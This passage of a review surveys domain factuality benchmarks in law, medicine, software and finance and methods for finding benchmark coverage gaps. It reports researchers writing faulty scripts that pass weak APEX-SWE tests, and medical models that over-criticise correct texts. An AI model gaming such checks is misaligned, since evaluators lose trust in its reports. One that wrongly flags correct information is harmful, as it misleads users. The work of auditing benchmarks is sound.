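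Even the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro running in the common ReAct agent framework, made at least one error on 89% of the questions. This figure is inflated because, for questions with a fixed answer, the team kept only those that six other models had got wrong in all four attempts.

The judge model's decisions also differed from legal experts' in 13% of cases, and checking each answer for 19 legal errors makes at least one false alarm more likely. If the model wrongly reported each error only 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would report at least one error in 62% of flawless answers. However, the agents made between 26% and 36% of the kinds of legal error that could apply to a question, which is probably too many for false alarms to explain.

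The result most relevant to short-answer tests is that, on average, 68% of the agents' correct answers had at least one legal error in the steps behind them. No agent had a rate below 61%. SimpleQA's grading would not penalize such errors unless they contradicted the reference answer. Some of these answers were probably correct by luck, because the filter had removed the questions that models could reliably answer by sound reasoning. Still, a lawyer usually needs the reasons as much as the conclusion, because an opponent will attack the reasons.

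The rate of legal errors also varied by area of law, from 65% of answers on legal theory to 95% on criminal procedure, which has more deadlines and steps to get wrong. A single score for law can therefore overstate how reliable a model is on criminal procedure, just as CodeSimpleQA's overall score overstated how well models answer software engineering questions.

### Medical models that find too many errors

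AI medical assistants often draw on web pages, so they need to recognise false statements in them. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 2,116 Chinese medical texts, mostly from an unpublished encyclopaedia. Half of the texts are correct, and the rest contain one error each. One text on varicose veins, for example, lists "intermittent cardiac arrest" among the symptoms. The models had to detect whether each text contained an error and, if so, locate it.

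He and colleagues scored the yes-or-no task with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are wrong and the share of wrong texts that are flagged. Three medical professionals averaged 75.2 out of 100, and the best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, scored 71.4. A program that called every text wrong would score 66.7, because half of the texts are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.6 and GPT-4o scored 67.4, so their answers are of little use for telling correct texts from wrong ones.

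The underlying problem is that the models flag correct texts as wrong, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". Their figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 caught 91% of the wrong texts but also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. XiaoYi, a specialised medical model, caught 76% and wrongly flagged about 38%. When the researchers had several copies of DeepSeek-R1 debate each text, the share of correct texts flagged rose to about 84%.

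A general quiz can't reveal whether a model tends to find fault with true statements, because it doesn't include any for the model to check. A model that guesses too readily when answering questions could also be too quick to object when checking someone else's text.

The comparison with professionals probably makes the models look worse than they are. The team removed every text that all seven of its filter models had classified correctly, then ranked those same seven models, including Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. As on SimpleDevQA, this lowers the filter models' scores, but the professionals took no part in the filter.

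### Remembering facts and reading documents

The legal research tools read documents, while most of the MedFact results come from models working from memory. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tested both skills on the same 1,130 biomedical questions. Six models answered once from memory and once with passages that contained the relevant evidence. The models also summarised research papers for specialists and for the public.

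People with medical training rated 20 responses from each task for factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 100. Answers written with the evidence averaged 87.3, and answers from memory averaged 62.7. The sample is small, but the gap is large and consistent with the results on software questions.

Afzal and colleagues also tested whether two programs could replace the experts. Both programs split each response into single claims and compared them with reference material and Wikipedia. One used GPT-4o mini, and the other used a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A third score counted a claim as correct only if both programs accepted it.

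| Task | Experts | GPT-4o mini | Small model | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a paper | 84.0 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Summary for the public | 88.7 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| Answer with evidence | 87.3 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Answer from memory | 62.7 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 |

The combined check's scores were within about four points of the experts' scores whenever the model had a document to work from. When the model answered from memory, the combined check's score was 31 points too low, while GPT-4o mini's alone was 25 points too high. The low score is probably because the model can make true statements from memory that the reference material doesn't cover.

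Matching averages are also weak evidence that an automated check works, because a program and an expert could give the same average score while objecting to different claims. Anyone comparing models' medical knowledge therefore still needs experts to check long answers written from memory, or has to use questions with short answers instead.

How much documents help a model depends on which ones it is given. DeepSeek-R1's score for locating errors rose from 60.5 to 68.2 when He et al. gave it three related texts from the collection they had used to build MedFact. It rose only to 62.2 with passages from medical journals and clinical guidelines. The larger gain is probably too optimistic, because the collection seems to include the originals of the test texts. A hospital's search system would more often return a guideline that is reliable but only loosely related to the question.

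In all three fields, giving models documents prevents many recall errors, but models still misread the documents. In law, for example, they can miss that a case is no longer valid. They make reading errors in software too, such as passing the wrong arguments to a newly documented function.

### False premises in finance, health and law

People often ask questions that rest on a mistake, and *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to them. Each of its 400 prompts, 200 on health and 100 each on finance and law, confidently states something false and then asks a question. One begins "As we know, cash is the least liquid asset" and asks why advisers recommend keeping an emergency fund in cash. A response passed if it would make a reader realise that the premise was false.

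Some models returned blank or garbled responses, so the table covers only the 225 prompts that all six models answered properly. The last column counts the failed responses across all 400 prompts.

| Model | Health | Finance | Law | All three | Failed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 94% | 78% | 86% | 77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 83% | 91% | 88% | 87% | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94% | 94% | 97% | 95% | 94 |
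| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 77% | 68% | 76% | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 83% | 70% | 77% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 93% | 93% | 91% | 0 |

Size mattered less than model family. Qwen3-4B did better than gpt-oss-120b, which has 30 times as many parameters, and gpt-oss-120b was hardly better than gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-Next-80B has the highest score in the table, but if failed responses count as wrong, GPT-5 scores 90% and Qwen3-Next-80B scores 73%. Some of the failures seem to come from safety filters, but a blank reply still leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

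The models rank similarly across these fields, with at least 12 of the 15 pairs in the same order in any two of them. This fits the earlier finding that rankings agree more when one team writes and grades all the questions, although different models led in law and health on AA-Omniscience.

In law, the models did better on the advanced prompts (88%) than on the basic ones (78%). Szelestey and colleagues suggest that popular legal myths in the training data may be responsible. If so, false claims that are repeated often in training text can make a model's answers worse. One basic prompt assumes that police can demand identification from anyone without a reason, then asks who authorises a search warrant, and only Qwen3-Next-80B corrected the premise.

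But the search warrant question has a correct answer whether or not the premise is true. The researchers also told every model to give only essential information, which discourages it from correcting a side remark. A model that replied only "a judge" would fail, even though it might well have known the law on identification. The scores therefore measure both what models know and whether they volunteer corrections.

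Magesh and colleagues included 22 questions with false premises, and the legal tools answered these more accurately than any other kind. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to no more than 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers. False premises seem to be a smaller problem in legal research than misread cases.

### The missing comparison with general benchmarks

None of these five studies ran a general factuality benchmark on the models it tested. He et al. write that SimpleQA lacks the domain-specific nuances that medicine requires. Zhou et al. similarly criticize general tests of agents for missing legal distinctions, but don't compare results. Both criticisms plausibly describe what the tests contain, but neither is evidence that a general score fails to predict a legal or medical one.

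Four models have both MedFact scores and SimpleQA scores from Haas and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. From best to worst, the order on SimpleQA is Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On MedFact's task of locating medical errors, the order is o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Three of the six pairs of models are in the same order on both tests and three are reversed, so the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is zero.

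Four models are too few to draw a conclusion from, especially since He and colleagues had used all of them except o3 as filters. On AdversaRiskQA, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b rank in the same order as on SimpleQA, but the two gpt-oss models are only three prompts apart.

### How the fields differ

The table compares the fields on four points that affect how much readers can trust a benchmark score. Only the entries for law and medicine in the last row come from measurements.

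| | Software | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an authority fix the answer? | Usually, for a given version | Often, but only within a jurisdiction | Partly, through guidelines that leave room for judgement | Yes for regulations and company accounts, no for forecasts |
| How fast do facts change? | With each release | With each new statute or ruling | Slowly for anatomy, faster for treatments | Daily for prices, slowly for principles |
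| Does a mistake show itself in use? | Often, through an error message | Rarely, until someone reads the source | Sometimes, but possibly after harm | Sometimes, when figures don't add up |
| Do experts agree? | Usually, because they can run the code | Graders agreed on 85% of answers | Professionals located 66% of the errors in MedFact | No figures from these tests |

Software is the easiest of the four fields to test, because researchers can often settle a disputed answer by running the code. Law also has authoritative sources, but a legal question must specify a date and jurisdiction to have one correct answer, much as a question about the Python library pandas must specify a version.

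In medicine, the reference answers are less reliable. The professionals who missed a third of MedFact's errors may have overlooked them or disagreed with the benchmark's labels. When qualified people differ this much from the reference answers, one model could score a few points higher than another because its answers match the labellers' judgement, not because they are more accurate.

Finance has the least evidence. AdversaRiskQA's financial prompts, which GPT-5 helped write, test textbook principles such as the effect of compound interest. They don't test whether a model knows this year's tax thresholds or what a company reported last quarter. On questions like these, an outdated answer can look as plausible as a current one.

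## How gaps in coverage are found

AdversaRiskQA has no questions about current tax thresholds. This is a coverage gap, meaning subject matter that users need but a benchmark tests little or not at all. A model gap is subject matter on which a model does badly. A model may answer questions about current thresholds correctly even if no benchmark includes them, and it may fail on subjects that every benchmark covers.

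Benchmarks also leave things out on purpose. SimpleQA's stated scope excludes facts that change over time. This is a problem only when someone uses the score to choose a model for questions about recent software.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps from limits of scope. A benchmark has a gap if its score doesn't check something that the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims require. If only the wider job requires it, the omission is a limit of scope. By this rule, a test presented as measuring knowledge of software has a gap if it leaves out databases, but a test presented as measuring only knowledge of function names does not.

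### What a gap does to a score

Suppose users ask a coding assistant about three subjects, and a benchmark covers two of them. The last column gives the share of questions that a model called Alder answers correctly.

| Subject | Share of users' questions | Share of the benchmark | Alder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | 40% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Design | 30% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Databases | 30% | 0% | unknown |

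The benchmark reports 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.84. If each subject counts as much as users need it, and *x* is Alder's unknown score on databases, the result is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × *x* = 0.54 + 0.3*x*

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the score weighted by need lies between 0.54 and 0.84. Alder's weighted score would match its reported score only if it answered every database question correctly. If it did as well on databases as on design, its weighted score would be 0.72.

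Anyone who knows what share of users' questions covers each topic can reweight the scores for interfaces and design without writing new questions. But reweighting cannot supply a score for databases, which the benchmark does not test. Because databases account for 30% of users' questions, the range of possible overall scores remains 30 points wide.

A gap can also change which model looks better. Suppose Birch scores 0.8 on interfaces and 0.9 on design. Its benchmark score is 0.82, just behind Alder's. When topics are weighted by need, Birch has 0.59 and Alder has 0.54 before databases are counted, so Birch is the better choice unless Alder is well ahead on databases.

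Even the range of 0.54 to 0.84 assumes that the benchmark's interface and design questions are about as hard as the ones users ask, which is probably not true because the benchmark's questions were filtered by difficulty.

### Comparing a benchmark with logs of real use

Conversation logs are the most direct source for how often users ask about each subject. Researchers sort the logged questions and the benchmark's questions into the same subjects and compare each subject's share of the two sets.

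The gaps that a chat log can reveal depend on whose conversations it contains. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two large public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M users came mainly to evaluate models, so their conversations are shorter and include more odd cases and ill-defined tasks. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and their requests are closer to everyday needs. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat's makers collected these conversations through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between April 2023 and May 2024. Lawyers with confidential files and companies with private code are unlikely to have used a service that required them to share their conversations.

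A log is also a poor check on a benchmark made from it. SimpleDevQA's questions come from WildChat, so comparing the two could show what the benchmark's makers left out, but not what WildChat's users never asked.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a survey of Danish workers and data from over four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude.ai. They took the 100 most common work tasks in the Claude data, which account for just over half of the prompts, and sorted them into six capabilities. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of this use and reviewing work to 58.9% (a task could count towards several capabilities). They found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or for data structuring, such as converting a list of references from one citation style to another.

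The lack of a benchmark for reviewing work looks like a serious gap, since MedFact showed how often models find fault with correct medical texts. But the shares of the log may be misleading. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs, and they suspect that developers dominate the log because developers send many prompts for each task. If one developer in an office sends 18 prompts a day and nine colleagues send two each, the developer accounts for half of the log. Such a log is reasonable to use for a developer benchmark, but a benchmark for the whole office should probably count people as well as prompts.

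The analysis also leaves out the less common tasks, which make up nearly half of the prompts. Rare questions can matter a great deal, such as those about the dose of an unusual drug. Logs also don't include questions that people have stopped asking because the answers were bad.

A benchmark built from real conversations may not resemble them. *K-Bench* (2026) gives the example of RealClawBench, which reconstructs 281 tasks from developers' sessions with AI agents. RealClawBench includes a task only if someone can write a program to check the result. *K-Bench* keeps requests that can't be checked this way, so it has to rely entirely on judges.

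*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rates benchmarks on eight aspects of how people interact with models. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, scored above zero on four of them. Arena-Hard, which consists of filtered Chatbot Arena prompts, did so on only one. Comparing a benchmark's finished questions with the log is therefore safer than trusting the benchmark because of where its questions came from.

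### Comparing a benchmark with lists of occupational tasks

Lists of what people do at work, the best-known of which is the US government's O\*NET database of occupations and their tasks, include occupations that hardly appear in public logs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to match examples from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O\*NET's categories. The examples were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management had 1.4% of the examples and law had 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

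Employment is only a rough guide to need, because a list of tasks doesn't show what people would ask a model. Task descriptions are also too general to reveal narrower gaps. One O\*NET task is to modify existing software to correct errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance. Questions about pandas and about a little-known payment library both fit that description. A benchmark with no database questions could still appear to cover the task.

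Hua and colleagues grouped 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities that occur in many occupations, such as troubleshooting, record-keeping, inspection and advising. The largest, analysis, has 1,732 statements, and the smallest, rule enforcement, has 30. For each benchmark task, they recorded the activity it represents, the test conditions, what the work has to produce, and which part of that product the score checks. Any part the score doesn't check is a possible gap.

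They tried this on one task from each of three benchmarks. GDPval covers work from 44 occupations, OfficeQA Pro tests reasoning over US Treasury documents, and APEX-SWE tests software engineering.

| Benchmark | Task | What the score checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Write a tool for assessing the risk of federal grant applicants | Experts' comparison with a professional's version, or a 54-point checklist | The checklist ignores whether the tool suits every type of applicant |
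| OfficeQA Pro | Compare defence spending from two periods, adjusted for inflation | The final number | Whether the number came from the right documents |
| APEX-SWE | Write a script that uploads a file of users | Whether the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place and format | Whether the uploaded rows match the original file |

In a real grants office, someone would also have to approve the risk assessment tool and file a record of the approval. GDPval doesn't require these steps and isn't presented as a test of them, so Hua and colleagues count their absence as a limit of scope.

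The APEX-SWE gap is the easiest to demonstrate. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third uploaded the whole file with scrambled email addresses. All three passed all six of the task's tests, but an additional check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file caught them all. The researchers read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and concluded that 13 would accept altered data, which they confirmed in two cases by running faulty scripts.

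A topic label would not reveal this kind of gap, since the task really is about record-keeping. The short-answer tests have a similar gap because, like OfficeQA Pro, they give full marks for a correct answer even if the model reached it by luck or bad reasoning. Many of the legal agents in LexAgentHallu reached correct answers this way.

The method's weakness is that it depends on people's judgement. When two authors described the three tasks independently, they agreed fully on 7 of the 12 fields (four for each task) and partly on the other five. The team then clarified its definitions, and a third author agreed fully with the final descriptions on 10 of the 12. This is encouraging, but the third author was describing the same three tasks that had prompted the clarifications. Some disagreements were about which activity a task represented, so two auditors could disagree about whether a benchmark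 covers record-keeping.

### Looking for missing concepts inside a model

Logs and task lists both require someone to choose the categories. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) instead use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to take the categories from inside a language model.

A model converts each word or piece of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every number is zero. Each position in the new list tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as cooking times in recipes or loops in programs. A language model then labels each position based on the texts that produce the highest values there. The autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues used for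 Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 65,000 positions.

To measure a benchmark's coverage, they run its questions through the model and add up the values for each concept. They first average the values over the length of each question so that long questions don't count for more. Then

coverage of a concept = the concept's total / the average total of all concepts

Suppose there are only three concepts, and a benchmark's totals are 24 for interfaces, 6 for design and 0 for databases. Dividing each total by the average, 10, gives coverage of 2.4, 0.6 and 0. If a second benchmark has totals of 2, 2 and 8, the average is 4 and the coverage is 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The average coverage across the two benchmarks is then 1.45, 0.55 and 1. Together they cover databases adequately, although the first has nothing on them.

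The average coverage within a benchmark is always 1, so the measure shows balance but not size. A benchmark with ten questions gets the same result as one with 10,000 if the mix of concepts is the same.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factuality, mathematics, reasoning and bias. A few concepts dominated the coverage, including discussions of English football. They counted 314 concepts as missing because their average coverage was below about 0.007. Several were legal, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements", and others concerned a model's explanations of its own limitations.

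Individual benchmarks missed far more concepts, with all but one lacking at least 30%. Most of these omissions are harmless, since a set of school maths problems doesn't need to cover football. When Bohacek and colleagues asked another model which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, the share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%. The relevance check is therefore essential, but it brings back the human or automated judgement that the method was supposed to reduce.

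The best evidence for the method comes from gaps that the researchers confirmed by other means. For SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in Python projects, the method indicated little coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of the benchmark's twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it suggested that questions on the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis were missing, and a search of the exam found none.

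The results were also stable when the team repeatedly removed a fifth of the questions at random. Autoencoders from two models produced similar themes, though not the same concepts.

Some of the other results are hard to believe. With the autoencoder for a small DeepSeek model, the concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". Yet one of the ten is MATH, a set of competition problems, many of which involve trigonometry. The label was probably wrong, or other positions in the list were responding to the same subject. A missing concept therefore doesn't prove there is a gap, but it is a reason to search the questions, as the researchers did with MMLU.

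The method also looks for model gaps by checking how often the model correctly answers questions that activate a concept. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it identified over 10,000 of about 16,000 concepts as weaknesses. The researchers report that these included all 43 weaknesses found by an earlier tool, AutoDetect, but a list that long was likely to include them. A concept can also score low just because it appears in the hardest questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge.

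A follow-up experiment examined one weakness, foreign names. A small Qwen model solved a logic problem in 8 of 10 attempts when the two characters had no names and in 3 of 10 when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. If names made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. The experiment also did not test English names, so names of any kind might have caused the drop.

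The most important limitation for professional knowledge is that the method can't detect that a concept is missing from a benchmark if the autoencoder lacks it too. A model trained before pandas 2.0, for example, presumably has no concept for the changes in that version, so a benchmark that ignored them would look complete even though programmers would be asking about them. The same goes for a new statute or an obscure library. Logs and experts are more useful for finding these gaps.

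### Grouping questions by skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no access to a model's internals. A language model first describes the skill each question requires. A second program converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar skills have similar lists. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into groups and keeps subdividing them until each group has one question. The language model names each group by summarising the smaller groups within it. The result is a tree with broad skills at the top and narrower ones further down.

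The program then searches the tree for branches where a model does badly. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

A statistical test keeps branches with few questions from counting as weak too easily. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model gets 16 of 40 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low or lower less than 1% of the time, so the branch counts as weak. A score of 2 out of 5 is also 40%, but a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low or lower about 32% of the time, so the branch would not count as weak.

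The program also avoids reporting a broad skill as weak when the problem is narrower. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, the program keeps searching the smaller branches and might find that the weakness is in abstract algebra.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the weak branches were useful by generating training problems for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on problems aimed at the weak branches improved its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general maths problems did. This is good evidence that the branches identify real weaknesses in the model.

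Some of the branches will still be false alarms, because the program doesn't adjust for the number of tests it performs. If a model's true accuracy is exactly at the threshold in 100 branches and each test has a 5% error rate, about five branches will look weak by chance.

A model's poor result in one branch can also reveal a fault in the benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a branch that the program had labeled as inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Someone who read only the branch's name would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 was worse at ethical communication than those models.

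EvalTree finds model gaps but can't find coverage gaps by itself, because it builds its tree from the benchmark's own questions. If a software benchmark has no database questions, its tree has no database branch. One solution would be to build the tree from users' questions and then place the benchmark's questions on it. Zeng and colleagues have already built a tree from WildChat and placed conversations from two other collections on it. Placing a benchmark's questions on that tree would show the benchmark's coverage gaps as empty branches, at least for the kinds of people who used WildChat.

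### Why topic labels overstate coverage

Reading a benchmark's list of topics is the simplest way to check its coverage, but also the most misleading. Wang and colleagues count a skill as covered if a single example involves it. By that measure, the 43 agent benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the skills in their list. But much of the effort goes into two skills, getting information and working with computers.

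The Remote Labor Index benchmark covers 5 of the 23 occupational fields (21.7%), but it contributed only nine tasks to the analysis, which can't show how well a model performs in five fields. GPT-5 assigned 77.1% of all examples to more than one field.

A benchmark's label can also be much broader than its questions. Miller and Tang chose SimpleQA as the best test of information retrieval, partly because it covers many topics. But their example of information retrieval is a request for the current price of mangoes in Australia, a question SimpleQA could never include because the answer changes.

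SimpleQA's science and technology questions about prize winners suggest that a label for software has the same problem. A question about the year a database program first appeared and a question about what happens when two users change the same record at once would both count as "databases", but only the second tests something a programmer needs at work. Anyone checking a benchmark should read a random sample of questions under each label, preferably with someone who works in the field.

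### Filling a gap and checking the result

If a comparison shows that a software benchmark has no database questions, the best source of new ones is a random sample of the database questions that users ask, because it keeps the natural mix of common and rare subjects. Selecting questions that current models get wrong would bring back the problems of a difficulty filter. Benchmark writers who keep only questions with one short answer should report how many they discarded, since those questions remain untested.

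Database specialists should then answer each question without seeing the reference answer, and say whether the question could come up in their work. The faulty scripts that Hua and colleagues wrote suggest another check, in which the benchmark's makers give the judge model answers they know to be wrong, such as a correct function with an incorrect default value, and see whether it rejects them.

The new topic also needs enough questions. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the margin of error is about

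1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The table gives the margin for a model that gets half of the questions right.

| Questions on the topic | Margin of error, either way |
|---|---|
| 12 | 28 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |

CodeSimpleQA has 12 questions on bioinformatics. With that few, a score of 50% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 22% to 78%, so the score is almost uninformative even though the benchmark includes the topic. With 400 questions, the range is 45% to 55%, which is precise enough to distinguish a subject where the model is weak from one where it is average.

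The formula is unreliable when there are few questions. If a model gets all 12 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. A standard exact method gives a range from about 74% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that margins from this kind of approximation are usually much too small for small benchmarks, and recommend other methods when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

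Even 400 questions can be too few if many of them are related. Ten questions written from the same page of a database manual are likely to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than ten from different pages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such groups can more than triple the margin of error. Tripling the margin for 400 questions would bring it to about 15 points, slightly wider than the margin for 50 unrelated questions.

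The number of questions needed also depends on what the user wants to know. In the earlier example, Alder's weighted score could lie anywhere from 0.54 to 0.84 because databases made up 30% of users' questions and its score on them was unknown. Suppose Alder now answers 6 of 12 new database questions correctly. Its weighted score becomes 0.69. Its database score is still uncertain by about 28 points either way, but this adds only about 0.3 × 28, or 8 points, of uncertainty either way to the weighted score. With 200 right out of 400, that falls to 1.5 points. A dozen questions therefore narrow the range of the overall score considerably, although they are far too few to show how accurately Alder answers database questions.

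The last check is to compare the revised benchmark with user questions that its makers haven't seen. If they reuse the log that they revised the benchmark to fit, the two will match largely for that reason. They also need to repeat the comparison from time to time, because new library versions raise questions that nobody could have asked when the first log was collected.
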